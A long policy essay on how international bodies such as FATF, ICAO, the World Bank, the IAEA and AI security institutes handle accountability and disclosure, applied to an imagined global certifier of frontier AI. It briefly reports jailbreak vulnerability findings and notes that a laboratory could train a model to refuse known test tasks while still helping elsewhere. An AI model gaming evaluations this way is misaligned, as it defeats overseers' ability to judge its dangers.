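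Banks may still react to FATF's lists, which the political scientist Julia Morse calls market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that banks and investors learn about a country's risk from the lists and may then restrict its access to capital, which pushes its government to change policy. A bank with little business in a listed country may find it cheaper to drop its customers there than to investigate them. Lagarda and Verastegui add that many banks sort countries into risk categories in automated systems, which they typically update when FATF publishes its statement. A listing can therefore affect a payment even if nobody at the bank has read the evaluation.

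### What a grey-listing costs

In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to measure the loss. This is hard because investors might avoid the countries FATF lists anyway, given their weak controls, and a listing may coincide with a global downturn. They collected quarterly data for 2000–2017 on 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing. Their main analysis kept 81 of these, including 28 that FATF had grey-listed.

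Other possible explanations included exchange rates, credit ratings, American interest rates and commodity prices. With their variants and interactions, there were 2,842 variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. Kida and Paetzold therefore used lasso, which chooses coefficients βⱼ to minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, λΣ|βⱼ|. The penalty shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors to zero.

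They ran lasso once to find what predicts capital inflows and again to find what predicts grey-listing. They then ran an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing and every variable that either run had selected. The second run picks up variables that barely seem to affect inflows but largely explain why FATF lists a country. If the regression left out such a variable, the estimated effect of listing might include that variable's effect.

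Capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP around a listing, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%. Measured separately, foreign direct investment was lower by 3.0%, portfolio investment by 2.9%, and other inflows, such as bank loans and trade credit, by 3.6%. Losing 7.6% of GDP in one quarter amounts to about 1.9% of a year's output. That is still a severe shock, since only about a quarter of the developing countries in the data had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

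The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Only about 0.7% of the observations were of grey-listing. Kida and Paetzold also defined "listing" as the period from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it, so their figure includes what investors did while the evaluation was still under way. With a window of one quarter on each side, the fall is 4.8%, and with four quarters it is 8.2%. When they used resampling to compensate for the small number of listings, they estimated falls of between 6.3% and 7.5%.

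Most of the earlier studies they review had found smaller effects. Kudrle found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens. Collin, Cook and Soramaki examined payment messages between banks and found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad, with no consistent change in the payments they sent. Morse reported a much larger effect, a fall of around 15% in the money foreign banks placed in listed countries, but missing data left only ten listed countries in her sample.

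Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) re-examined Morse's model in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*. In the final version, from 2024, they reproduced her result and then removed the control variables, which had excluded most countries because of missing data. This raised the number of observations from 656 to 2,680. The estimated fall shrank to 2–3% and was no longer statistically significant. Their margin of error includes a fall of 6% but not one of 15%. They also found no significant reduction in portfolio inflows, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

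Their explanation is that banks have better information than FATF's lists provide. A bank has to consult dozens or hundreds of official lists, which often conflict, and it can buy a risk profile of an individual customer from a specialist company. This is hard to reconcile with the automated country categories that Lagarda and Verastegui describe. Banks probably use both individual profiles and country categories, but nobody seems to have measured how much they rely on each.

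Lagarda and Verastegui have the newest estimates. In data on 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, they find that banking and capital inflows fall after a listing by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, between a sixth and a third of the IMF figure. They also compare flows just before and after FATF publishes a listing, which should remove the effect of slower changes in the country, and find a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. The losses are concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. When FATF removes a country from the list, only 40–70% of the lost inflow returns.

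Grey-listing therefore probably does some financial harm, though less than the IMF study suggests. Case-Ruchala and Nance describe the lists as a "rational myth" because governments change their laws in expectation of financial punishment, whether or not it would come. Nershi (2024) writes in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* that FATF achieved near-universal adoption of its standards through listing, a process that remains controversial among small and developing countries. An AI body could likewise use a threat to get governments to change their laws, even if nobody knew how much harm it would do.

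The slow recovery after delisting is a problem for any remedy. If the AI body wrongly refused a certificate and corrected itself a year later, the laboratory's customers in B would probably have signed contracts with a competitor by then.

### Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement on technical barriers

A treaty can also give legal weight to rules that had none when adopted. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, where a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, members must use it "as a basis for their technical regulations", which are compulsory requirements for products. They may depart from it only if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Article 5.4 contains a similar rule for how governments test and certify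 products.

Under Article 2.5, the WTO presumes that a regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows the international standard and serves an aim such as safety or national security, although another member can try to prove otherwise. This gives a cautious trade ministry a second reason to copy the international text.

Suppose the AI body publishes a limit on how much help a model may give to hackers, and country B adopts a stricter one. Country A could then challenge B's rule at the WTO for departing from the standard. B might well win, since a country may choose its own level of protection and could argue that the standard was too weak to achieve it. But B would need evidence and good trade lawyers. If B chose a laxer limit, it would probably face no challenge, because WTO complaints come from governments whose exporters have lost sales. The WTO rule therefore puts more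 pressure on countries that want stricter limits than on those that want laxer ones.

The status of a standard can change after its adoption. The Codex Alimentarius Commission had been writing voluntary food standards since the 1960s. In 1995, the WTO's food safety agreement took effect and named Codex as the reference for national rules. Some delegates had accepted standards because their governments could ignore them, and doing so now became riskier.

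Article 2.4 might not apply to frontier AI. The agreement covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service, for which the WTO's rules on international standards are weaker. A surgical robot containing the same model would be a good. The agreement also defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. A club that A and B founded with a few other countries would not qualify, so Article 2.4 would not support its standards until it opened membership to all WTO members, including countries like C.

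### From an adverse evaluation to a closed market

In the invented case, the body's assessors conclude that the model gives usable help to someone attacking a hospital network. If they have made a mistake, such as testing an early version without its safeguards, it is easiest to correct at this point. The laboratory could point out the mistake if the body lets it see a draft, and a senior scientist at the body could order another test. B's ministry and A's government can do little, because they may not yet know there is a problem.

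The member states then vote on the certificate, and A's influence depends on the voting rule. FATF lists countries by consensus, so a country with enough allies among the members can stay off the list. Certification has the opposite default, because a model has no certificate until the body grants one. If granting a certificate requires consensus, any member with a rival laboratory can block it, and A cannot override the objection. If refusing one requires consensus, A can block every refusal of its own laboratory's model, however dangerous the model is. Majority voting prevents a single member from blocking either decision, but A may be outvoted.

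When the body refuses a certificate, people with no official role in the scheme, such as insurers, learn of it. No certificate for frontier models exists, so no insurer has had to react to one, but shipping offers a comparison. Marine insurers ordinarily expect a ship to hold a certificate from a classification society, a private organisation that inspects hulls and machinery. A shipowner without one will struggle to trade, whatever the law of the ship's home country allows.

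An insurer in B might similarly exclude losses involving uncertified models from its hospital policies. Hospitals might ask for the certificate when they invite bids for software, and cloud companies might stop hosting the model even where the law does not require a certificate. Any of these organizations could look at the evidence and make an exception, but most would not bother, because they would gain little if they were right and be blamed if they were wrong.

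Under B's own law, the minister could let the model in if the statute contains a power to override the body, and parliament could create that power if it does not. The laboratory could also ask a court in B to review the ministry's decision. But to override the body, the minister would need a reason to think the assessors were wrong, which is difficult to find without a national team that can test the model. The minister would also have to consider what newspapers would say after an attack.

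A's government could still negotiate with B or bring a trade complaint. But trade disputes usually take years, and by then the laboratory will have replaced the model several times. The government therefore has its best chance of changing the outcome while the findings are still in draft and the members have not yet voted.

If the assessors instead pass a dangerous model by mistake, most of these checks disappear. B's ministry receives a valid certificate, and insurers and buyers find it reassuring. C has no vote on the certificate, which takes effect without relying on any of C's laws.

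### The argument from consent

A defender of the system could reply that there is no accountability gap. B's parliament chose to require the certificate and can stop requiring it. The member states founded the body, fund it, appoint its leaders and may leave. On this view, the laboratory should complain to B, and C should have joined the body. Kingsbury and colleagues describe a legal version of this argument, which they reject. They report that many international lawyers regard administration as the work of states, because international bodies may coordinate and assist but lack executive power.

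The reply is partly right. B's law does close the market, and B's government should not be allowed to avoid responsibility for it by blaming the body. States also refuse to follow international standards more often than claims of irresistible pressure suggest, as the EU did with Basel's capital rules. If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right about FATF, refusal may have milder consequences than many governments fear.

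But a state that consents to a treaty has not consented to each later decision made under it. B may have joined to keep out dangerous models and then have to exclude a safe one. A government's consent is also weak evidence that the laboratory or the patients would agree, since the government may have traded their interests for something else. C has not consented at all. How easily a state can refuse also depends on what other countries do. If only B requires the certificate, A's laboratory can sell elsewhere, and A can ignore the body. If most large markets require it, A is still legally free to refuse, but its laboratory has almost nowhere to sell.

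Whether states control the body is therefore partly an empirical question. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) distinguishes seven mechanisms for holding the powerful to account. The table applies them to the invented body.

| Mechanism | What it would mean for the certifier | Who could use it | Who could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors discipline or dismiss assessors and directors | The director, and states that can assemble a majority to replace the director | The laboratory and C |
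| Supervisory | An assembly of members questions the body and changes its instructions | Member states, especially those with expert staff | C, and members with nobody to send |
| Fiscal | Funders demand reports and threaten to stop paying | Large contributors | Small contributors and non-members |
| Legal | A court or tribunal holds the body to its own rules | Whoever the treaty or B's law gives standing | Probably C's patients |
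| Market | Buyers and investors stop relying on its certificates | Large buyers, where the certificate is voluntary | Buyers in B, where the law requires it |
| Peer | Other testing organisations check and criticise its work | Countries with capable AI security institutes | Countries without one |
| Public reputational | Journalists, researchers and campaigners damage its good name | Anyone, if they have information | People who never learn of the decision |

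Grant and Keohane's market and reputational mechanisms can also work against accountability. Banks and buyers might punish a careless certifier through their reactions to its decisions, but those same reactions give the decisions force. A hospital will rarely boycott the certifier over a bad evaluation that it has no means of detecting.

### Votes, money and the power to leave

Votes give member states supervisory control, but even a powerful member can be outvoted. In 1995 the Codex Commission voted by 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions, to adopt standards that allowed residues of certain growth hormones in beef. The European Union had banned such beef and opposed the standards. The United States and Canada then relied on the standards in a WTO case against the ban. Europe lost in 1998, mainly because it had no adequate risk assessment, but it kept the ban. The United States responded with punitive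 tariffs on about $117 million of European exports a year.

Europe could refuse to comply because $117 million was a trivial part of its trade, so its refusal supports the argument from consent less than it first appears to. A country that sells most of its exports to one large market could not have afforded to refuse.

The same states also have more influence through the budget. If A pays a third of the body's costs, the director will take notice when A hints that it may pay late. C pays nothing, so it has nothing to withhold, and a small member's contribution might not cover one assessor's salary. Threatening to withhold funding is also a poor way to correct mistakes, because it works equally well whether the body tested a model badly or tested it well and embarrassed A.

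The power to appoint and dismiss has the same weakness. Kingsbury and colleagues recount that José Bustani lost his post as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical sites, after confrontations with the United States over inspections. An international labour tribunal later upheld parts of his complaint. From a powerful member's point of view, hierarchical accountability had worked, but the next director might hesitate to inspect a site that the United States preferred to keep closed. An AI certifier would face a similar temptation to overlook a failed test by a powerful member's leading laboratory.

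National legislation is the strongest control in the invented case, and B holds it because B has the market. No law that A's parliament passes can open that market to the model. B could weaken its control by joining a scheme like the one Trager and colleagues propose, under which a country that dropped its import ban might lose its own certificate.

Withdrawal has similar limits. If A leaves the body, it loses its vote, but its laboratory still needs a certificate to sell in B. If B leaves and repeals its law requiring certificates, the body's refusal to certify loses much of its force. A large importer can therefore make a serious threat to leave, whereas an exporter or a small state that leaves mainly harms itself.

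FATF's record fits this pattern, though it doesn't prove that power explains it. Kida and Paetzold's list of grey-listed countries for 2000–2017 includes none of the G7 founders. FATF did list Argentina, Greece and Turkey, which were also members, so membership alone did not protect a country. The G7 countries may have had better controls. FATF also evaluates them. In October 2026 its plenary adopted a report on the United States, which was to be published in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. But banks could hardly stop dealing with the United States if that report were bad, so the threat behind a listing would be much weaker.

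Small states have had some success by persuasion. FATF (2024) changed its criteria to give priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. It normally leaves out the least developed countries unless it finds a significant money-laundering risk. In October 2026 it also agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little administrative capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had received the lowest rating for effectiveness.

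These changes came even though small states could not outvote or defund anyone, but they came 24 and 26 years after FATF published its first list in 2000. They also help countries that FATF evaluates, which at least know they have a grievance. Before it could embarrass anyone, C would have to find out that the AI body had certified a model and then show that the evaluation had missed something.

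## What the bodies publish about rules, reasons and results

A hospital association in C could learn that the body had certified a dangerous model only from what the body published or what somebody leaked. A body can be very open about its rules and still hide how it applies them. It could publish its rules, the evidence behind a decision, its reasons, its members' votes, and the interests of the people who decided. Each of these lets an outsider check something different.

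Suppose the model succeeds in three of 20 simulated break-ins to hospital networks, and the body certifies it anyway. If the rules are public, the laboratory knows what it has to achieve, and the association can argue that the limit is too lax. But neither can tell from the rules whether the assessors followed them. The evidence would include the three successes, the version of the model and whether its safeguards were on. Another team could use this evidence to repeat the test or notice that the assessors had tested the wrong version.

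Reasons explain how the assessors applied the rules to the evidence. The assessors may have judged that the three networks were unrealistically easy to attack, or they may have overlooked the successes. The scores are the same in both cases, so an outsider who sees only the scores cannot tell which happened.

Voting records help people question governments. If B's delegate voted for the certificate, B's parliament can ask why. However, delegates may find it harder to compromise when their votes are public, and Kingsbury sees a persistent tension between transparency and negotiated settlements. A register of interests would show whether an assessor owned shares in the laboratory. Owning shares would not prove the evaluation wrong, but it would give others a reason to repeat it.

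### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments enforce them. It does not audit airlines. Its audit programme therefore resembles the certification of countries that Trager and colleagues propose for AI, although ICAO issues no certificate.

The audits began as a voluntary scheme after some states complained in 1995 that ICAO could not tell whether others were meeting their obligations. ICAO carried out 67 assessments in two years and showed the results only to the state concerned, according to its *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. *Implications of Transparency* (Blumenkron, 2009) explains the early secrecy as a way to build trust between the state and its auditors. In 1999 the audits became mandatory, and ICAO began giving every member state a summary of the results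 through a secure website.

At the ICAO Assembly in 1998, states disagreed about how much of the audit findings to release. Blumenkron counts 41 states in favour of releasing more, nearly all of them European or North American. Another 53, all African, regarded the findings as confidential and wanted technical help to correct their faults. The Assembly agreed by consensus on greater transparency but urged states to use the results only for safety. By July 2004, 36 audited states had not made appropriate progress on their plans to correct deficiencies. The Assembly adopted a new strategy that combined wider disclosure with more assistance, and ICAO started to share full reports with all its members.

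The public was the last to get access to ICAO's audit results. At a conference in March 2006, the heads of national aviation authorities agreed to post the results on ICAO's public website within two years, and ICAO promised to list the states that missed the deadline (ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006)). FlightGlobal reported that six African states, Panama and Cuba had argued at the conference for sharing the results only with governments, because publication might hurt their airlines or tourism. Their fear was reasonable, since the Assembly could not require tourists to use the results only for safety. Even so, 188 of the 190 member states eventually agreed to publish, according to FlightGlobal.

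Each state could agree to publish either its full audit report or a one-page chart, according to AeroSafety World (2008), a Flight Safety Foundation magazine. In mid-2008 the public could download results from the current round of audits for 28 states, only 14 of which had posted a full report. The full reports averaged 152 pages, whereas the chart rated a country from 1 to 10 on eight elements of safety oversight. Australia had put its entire 1999 report online, according to AeroSafety World (2007), but later chose the chart. Britain, Denmark and Sweden also switched from full summary reports to the chart.

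The full reports were much more useful than the chart, which could show that a country did badly at surveillance but not why. From the reports, AeroSafety World found that seven of the 14 states, including Canada, Italy and New Zealand, had no systematic way to identify where their rules differed from ICAO's standards. Readers could also see which findings a government disputed and whether it lacked money or staff.

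ICAO also posted its replies to safety recommendations from states, including its reasons. After a Boeing 767 crashed in 2002, South Korea recommended that flight plans include the aircraft's approach category, so that controllers would know which landing limits applied. ICAO refused because controllers cannot make a crew comply with those limits. Because this reason was public, a pilot who disagreed could respond to it directly, for example by arguing that a controller could still warn the crew.

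Anyone can now compare countries' scores in ICAO's *USOAP Results*, an online viewer. A state's score is the percentage of applicable audit questions on which it was satisfactory. Every question counts equally, so two countries with a score of 70% may have very different faults. ICAO (2025) also names the states with unresolved "significant safety concerns", which are failures of oversight that create an immediate risk. At the end of 2024 there were nine such concerns, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ICAO gives member states the full technical details, while it warns the public that such a concern does not necessarily mean that a particular airline is unsafe. It advises travellers to consult national travel advisories instead.

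Security audits, which cover matters such as passenger screening, are still secret. At the end of 2024, 11 states had 24 unresolved security concerns between them, but ICAO identified those states only on a secure portal. ICAO says publishing the gaps could help people plan attacks. An evaluation of a model's hacking skills raises both issues, because the patients in C need a warning but the details could help the criminals in B.

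ICAO claims that the transparency of its safety audits has been "instrumental" in making aviation the safest form of transport. As evidence, it compares the number of fatal accidents since the audits began with a projection from the 1975–1999 accident rate. Accidents fell while the projection rose. But ICAO attributes the fall to several initiatives by states and the industry as well as to the audits, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of publication from the effects of the audits themselves or of better aircraft.

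ICAO's newer audit data are less favorable. Between 2022 and 2024, scores rose in 25 cases, by 11.2 points on average, but fell in 17, by 17.0 points on average, although the scores were public. The total losses slightly exceeded the gains. ICAO chooses whom to audit partly by risk, so these countries are a poor sample of the world.

### The World Bank's presumption of disclosure

An ICAO member could choose to release only the chart, whereas the World Bank has since 2010 allowed access to any information it holds unless it falls under a list of exceptions, according to its *Access to Information*. This helps people who do not know exactly which document they need, because the Bank has to justify withholding information.

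If the World Bank refuses a request for information, the requester can appeal first to an internal committee and then to a board of three outside experts. The Bank's president nominates the experts and its executive directors endorse them, but the Bank describes the board as impartial and publishes its decisions. *Appeals Body Says World Bank Violated Access Policy* (McIntosh, 2014) describes a case the Bank lost. The website FreedomInfo.org had asked to see the information requests that other people sent to the Bank in October 2013, and the Bank refused. The board rejected all the Bank's arguments and ordered disclosure, noting that the Bank could have blacked out any confidential details.

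An applicant can argue either that the Bank broke its own policy or that the public interest should override an exception. According to the World Bank, the second argument is available only for corporate administrative matters, internal deliberations and some financial information. *World Bank Appeals Board Issues First Decisions* (2013) describes a case in which an applicant wanted two reports. The committee considered the public interest in one report and found it insufficient to override the exception. It had no power to consider the public interest in the other, which contained information that a member country or third party had provided in confidence.

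Under the same rule, the certifying body could probably withhold most of the important information about a frontier model. The laboratory would supply its safety documents in confidence, so the hospital association could not argue that patients' lives outweighed the laboratory's interest in secrecy. The body could avoid this by letting its appeals board weigh the public interest against any exception to disclosure, though laboratories would then be more careful about what they handed over.

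The World Bank publishes the decisions of its board of executive directors, who represent the member countries. But under its *Access to Information Policy* (2010), it does not release communications between the directors' offices and the governments they represent, so citizens may not find out what their own government told its director to do. According to the Bank's *Access to Information Handbook*, no one can appeal when the directors restrict access to their own records.

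Few people appeal. The Bank's internal committee decided 38 appeals in five years, according to *World Bank Notes Fifth Anniversary of Access Policy* (2015). The Bank received 685 requests in the 2013 financial year and 39% fewer in the next, mostly, it said, because it had put more documents online. The number of appeals may be low because most people got what they wanted, but outsiders could not check this because the Bank did not disclose which requests it had refused.

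### Free access to standards

In the EU, private standards organisations write many of the detailed rules for products. The European Commission can ask them for a "harmonised" standard, and authorities presume that a product that meets the standard complies with the law. The organisations sell the texts, so a person might have to pay to find out what the law expects.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards in 2018, most of them about toy safety. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024), the Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property. On 5 March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled for the organisations. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money*, summarises the ruling as requiring free access to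 harmonised standards because they become part of EU law. The court did not decide whether copyright can protect the standards.

A later applicant complained in July 2024 that the Commission had not answered a request for standards in time. In November the Commission sent a link that required an EU login (European Commission (2025)). It could not supply the full English text of one standard, on environmental labels, because it held only the cover and foreword. An AI certifier could likewise have almost nothing to disclose if its assessors examined a laboratory's evidence on the laboratory's computers and took no copies.

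Publishers of standards also worry about money. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sued the Commission in December 2024 over access to international standards. They argued that it had failed to consult them or to properly assess whether there was an overriding public interest in releasing international standards, as distinct from harmonised ones, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025).

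ISO and IEC, which have a joint committee on AI, earn royalties from standards that are mostly behind a paywall. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that involving government institutes could widen access, because the institutes do not depend on royalties. That seems right, but someone would have to replace the lost royalties, or the committee might depend even more on companies that can afford to send experts. Free access to a standard would let the hospital association read the limit on hacking skills, but it would not show how a particular model had performed.

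### What AI security institutes release

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have mainly published evidence. They do not certify models, so they have no votes to disclose or decisions to justify. In 2024 the British institute said it would publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential, because people could manipulate a test if they knew its contents. But it has released Inspect, its evaluation software, which lets other teams build tests in the same way without seeing the secret questions.

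The British institute published its first substantial results in May 2024, covering five models under colour names such as Red and Purple. It reported that the models it tested against basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, were highly vulnerable. It did not say whose models these were, so a hospital choosing a model, for example, could not use the results to avoid them.

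Six months later the two institutes published a joint report on a named model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested its safeguards and its capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and called their findings preliminary. The report was detailed enough for a specialist to criticise, but Anthropic had released the model four weeks earlier, so outsiders could not have used the report to oppose the release.

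In September 2025 the American centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Outsiders could check much of it, because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. They had reason to check, since the centre belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, and the commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. This doesn't mean the results were wrong, but a reader in China or C would want more than the centre's word for them.

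The institutes' international network has also published joint tests. In its first exercise, in November 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages and its tendency to invent facts about a document. A later exercise covered AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The main purpose was to compare methods. An appeals board would need to know how much a test's set-up can change the score before treating a narrow failure as proof. But the network chose models that several institutes could run, and an outsider cannot judge from the methods published for those models how well an institute tested an unreleased one.

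### The UN Panel

The UN's Scientific Panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) welcomed it as a contrast with leaders and technology executives making plans at the G7. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies helped to found. She argues that rigour is not enough and that scientists must also publish, debate and revise their findings.

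The General Assembly set some public rules for the Panel in 2025. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN staff cannot be members. The Panel's annual report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. These rules reduce the chance that one government or laboratory will dominate the Panel, but requiring members to disclose interests to the UN is less useful to outsiders than a public register would be.

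Authorship and review matter just as much. If a chapter said that models gave hackers little help, a critic would want to know who drafted it, whether any reviewer objected, and how the drafters replied. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts and the authors' responses. Doing the same would be an easy way for the AI Panel to show its reasons, and it would not require anyone to release a dangerous test result.

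| What a body can disclose | ICAO safety audits | World Bank | British and American AI institutes | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Audit areas and scoring formula | Access policy and its exceptions | General approach and some software, with many test details secret | The Assembly's terms for the Panel |
| Evidence | Scores for everyone, and full technical findings on serious concerns for member states | Anything the Bank holds, unless an exception applies | Selected results, sometimes after release | A public assessment |
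| Reasons | In full reports, where a state publishes them | Public rulings on second-stage appeals | Interpretation of results, but no decision to certify | The assessment's own arguments |
| Votes | None on individual findings | Board decisions, but not directors' communications with governments | None | The Assembly's vote to approve the members |
| Interests | Names of states that lend auditors | Ethics proceedings for board officials usually secret | Ownership by government is public | Members must disclose conflicts |

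### Who can use the information

Supporters of transparency often assume that someone will act once findings are published. In aviation, another regulator usually does. In March 2015 Japan blocked new flights by Thai airlines after an ICAO audit found serious faults in Thailand's oversight. ICAO did not put its public red flag on Thailand until June. Japan's officials could act because they received the findings, understood them and controlled Japanese airspace. A passenger who saw the red flag in June could only choose another airline, probably without knowing whether it was any safer.

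In the invented case, B's ministry would be in Japan's position. Kingsbury notes that national agencies deciding whether to recognise a global body's decisions may consider whether the body was transparent and gave reasons. B could refuse any certificate that came without reasons, and the body would probably start to give them because B has the market. C could read the same documents but could not apply the same pressure, because it would have no certificate to refuse.

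Giving information only to governments would therefore leave out the people with the strongest motive to look for a mistake. Officials in A and B may understand the evaluation and still keep quiet about a fault, since both governments want the model on sale. The hospital association has the motive but may have nobody who can interpret the results. If the body publishes them, a university in another country can interpret them for the association, and the body doesn't have to guess who will find the error. This is the best argument for publishing to everyone, and it holds even if almost nobody reads the reports.

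But the university cannot withdraw the certificate. FreedomInfo.org got its documents because three experts could order the Bank to release them, and the two non-profits got the toy standards because a court could overrule the Commission. The court case took more than five years from the first request. The association would need a right to make the body reconsider sooner, while the model was still in use.

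## Evaluation data that cannot be made public

A university can check an evaluation for the hospital association only if the body releases the results, and some results would be dangerous to release. Suppose the body also tests whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The assessors give the model 40 tasks from different stages of making one, first with its safeguards off and then with them on. The model does as well as a specialist on 22 tasks with the safeguards off, and still gives usable help on two with them on. The test record includes the model's answers, some of which a terrorist could use.

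The body may have up to four reasons to keep evaluation data secret: hazardous knowledge, trade secrets, national security, and the need to keep test questions out of training data. Each justifies withholding different material, from different people, for a different length of time, so keeping the whole record secret would hide a lot of harmless information.

### Four reasons for withholding data

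Hazardous knowledge is information that would help someone cause serious harm. Here it includes the model's correct answers and, more dangerously, the assessors' marking guide, which also answers the 18 of 40 tasks that the model failed. The delegates who vote on the certificate don't need to see any of this, and neither do most of the body's own staff. The information stays dangerous for as long as the weapon would work, so the body may never be able to release it. But nobody can make a weapon from the fact that the model passed 22 of the 40 tasks. Scores for each stage are riskier, because a terrorist could learn from them when to trust the model.

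Trade secrets include the model's source code, its training methods and its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The laboratory wants to keep these from competitors, but that is no reason to keep them from a regulator. Training methods lose their value as secrets once rivals have worked them out. The weights need protection for longer, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. Trade secret protection is meant to stop competitors from copying a product, so it does not justify hiding from customers that the product is dangerous, even if a bad score might cost the laboratory sales.

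National security is a reason to keep secret what governments know about threats and their own weaknesses. If A's intelligence service tells the assessors which step a terrorist group cannot manage, the assessors can write a task about that step. A would want to hide the task from other states, including members of the body, in case it exposed an informant. A would also decide when to release the task, which might not be for decades. This reason is the easiest to abuse, because only A can judge whether the claim is true, and A would like its laboratory to sell the model.

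Test questions must be kept private because developers train language models on text from the internet. A model trained on the 40 tasks may answer from memory, which makes its score a poor guide to its abilities. A misleading score is more dangerous when the safeguards are on, since a laboratory could train the model to refuse those 40 tasks but still help with others. The laboratory that owns the model is therefore the main party that must not see the questions. Once the body retires the test, it can publish any questions that are not hazardous.

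| Reason | What to withhold | Mainly from whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Correct answers and the marking guide | Everyone except a few specialists | Possibly for ever |
| Trade secrets | Weights, source code and training methods | Competitors | Until rivals have caught up, or longer for weights |
| National security | Intelligence behind a task | Other states and people without clearance | Until the state that supplied it agrees |
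| Test integrity | Questions and their format | The laboratory, and anyone who might put them online | Until the body retires the test |

None of these reasons normally justifies withholding the limit the body applied, the number of tasks, the total scores or the version of the model. A score showing that the safeguards do not work is harder to publish, because terrorists would learn from it which model to use. It makes sense to delay publication briefly while the laboratory repairs the safeguards, but the body itself should decide how long the delay lasts.

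### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has long experience of keeping such secrets. Its inspectors enter nuclear plants and see details that might help the owners' commercial rivals or someone building a bomb. The agency's 1972 model agreement, which appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), forbids the agency to publish what it learns or share it with any state, organisation or person. The main exception lets the agency give specific details to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, and to staff who need the information, but only as far as the agency's work requires.

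Under the 1972 text, the agency may publish a summary of the nuclear material under safeguards only if the Board decides to and every state concerned agrees. Under the older rules, from the 1960s, the Board could publish summary lists without asking those states.

Governments still learn much more than the public. According to FDD (2017), published by an American think tank, the IAEA's annual Safeguards Implementation Report shows how well verification is working and how the agency uses its inspectors. The public receives a separate statement with the overall conclusions. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (IAEA, 2015) went to the Board marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only", although a copy later appeared on a blog about arms control law. Its opening page reported that Iran had carried out 16 of 18 agreed measures. The restriction therefore seems to have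 covered some harmless material, since this information could hardly have helped anyone build a bomb.

The overall conclusions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) show readers where it lacked evidence and why, but readers cannot recheck the conclusions it did reach. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency reached a conclusion that year for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 had an old version of a simplified agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said its terms significantly limited what inspectors could establish.

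A certifier of frontier AI should not copy the veto in the 1972 rule. That veto would let A stop the certifier from publishing even the total score of a model from A's own laboratory, so people in C would learn only that a certificate existed.

A more useful agency rule lets a state ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises, so that the agency never takes a copy, but the state must keep the information available for the agency to examine again. A laboratory could likewise keep its model weights and documents on its own computers if it preserved the exact version the assessors had tested. Otherwise it might replace the model within months, and an appeals panel would have nothing to examine.

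### Chemical inspections and the commission without cases

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, many of them commercial, under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* makes information confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General thinks disclosure could harm that state or the working of the treaty. But every member state routinely receives the other members' initial and annual declarations, along with general reports on the results of verification, so governments can check on one another directly as well as through a board. The public can see general information that the member states decide to release, and more if the state concerned consents.

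Much of the annex covers how staff handle confidential information. Inspectors may ask only for information they need, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The organisation must tell a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and staff must, where necessary, make them less sensitive before anyone outside the organisation and the inspected state reads them.

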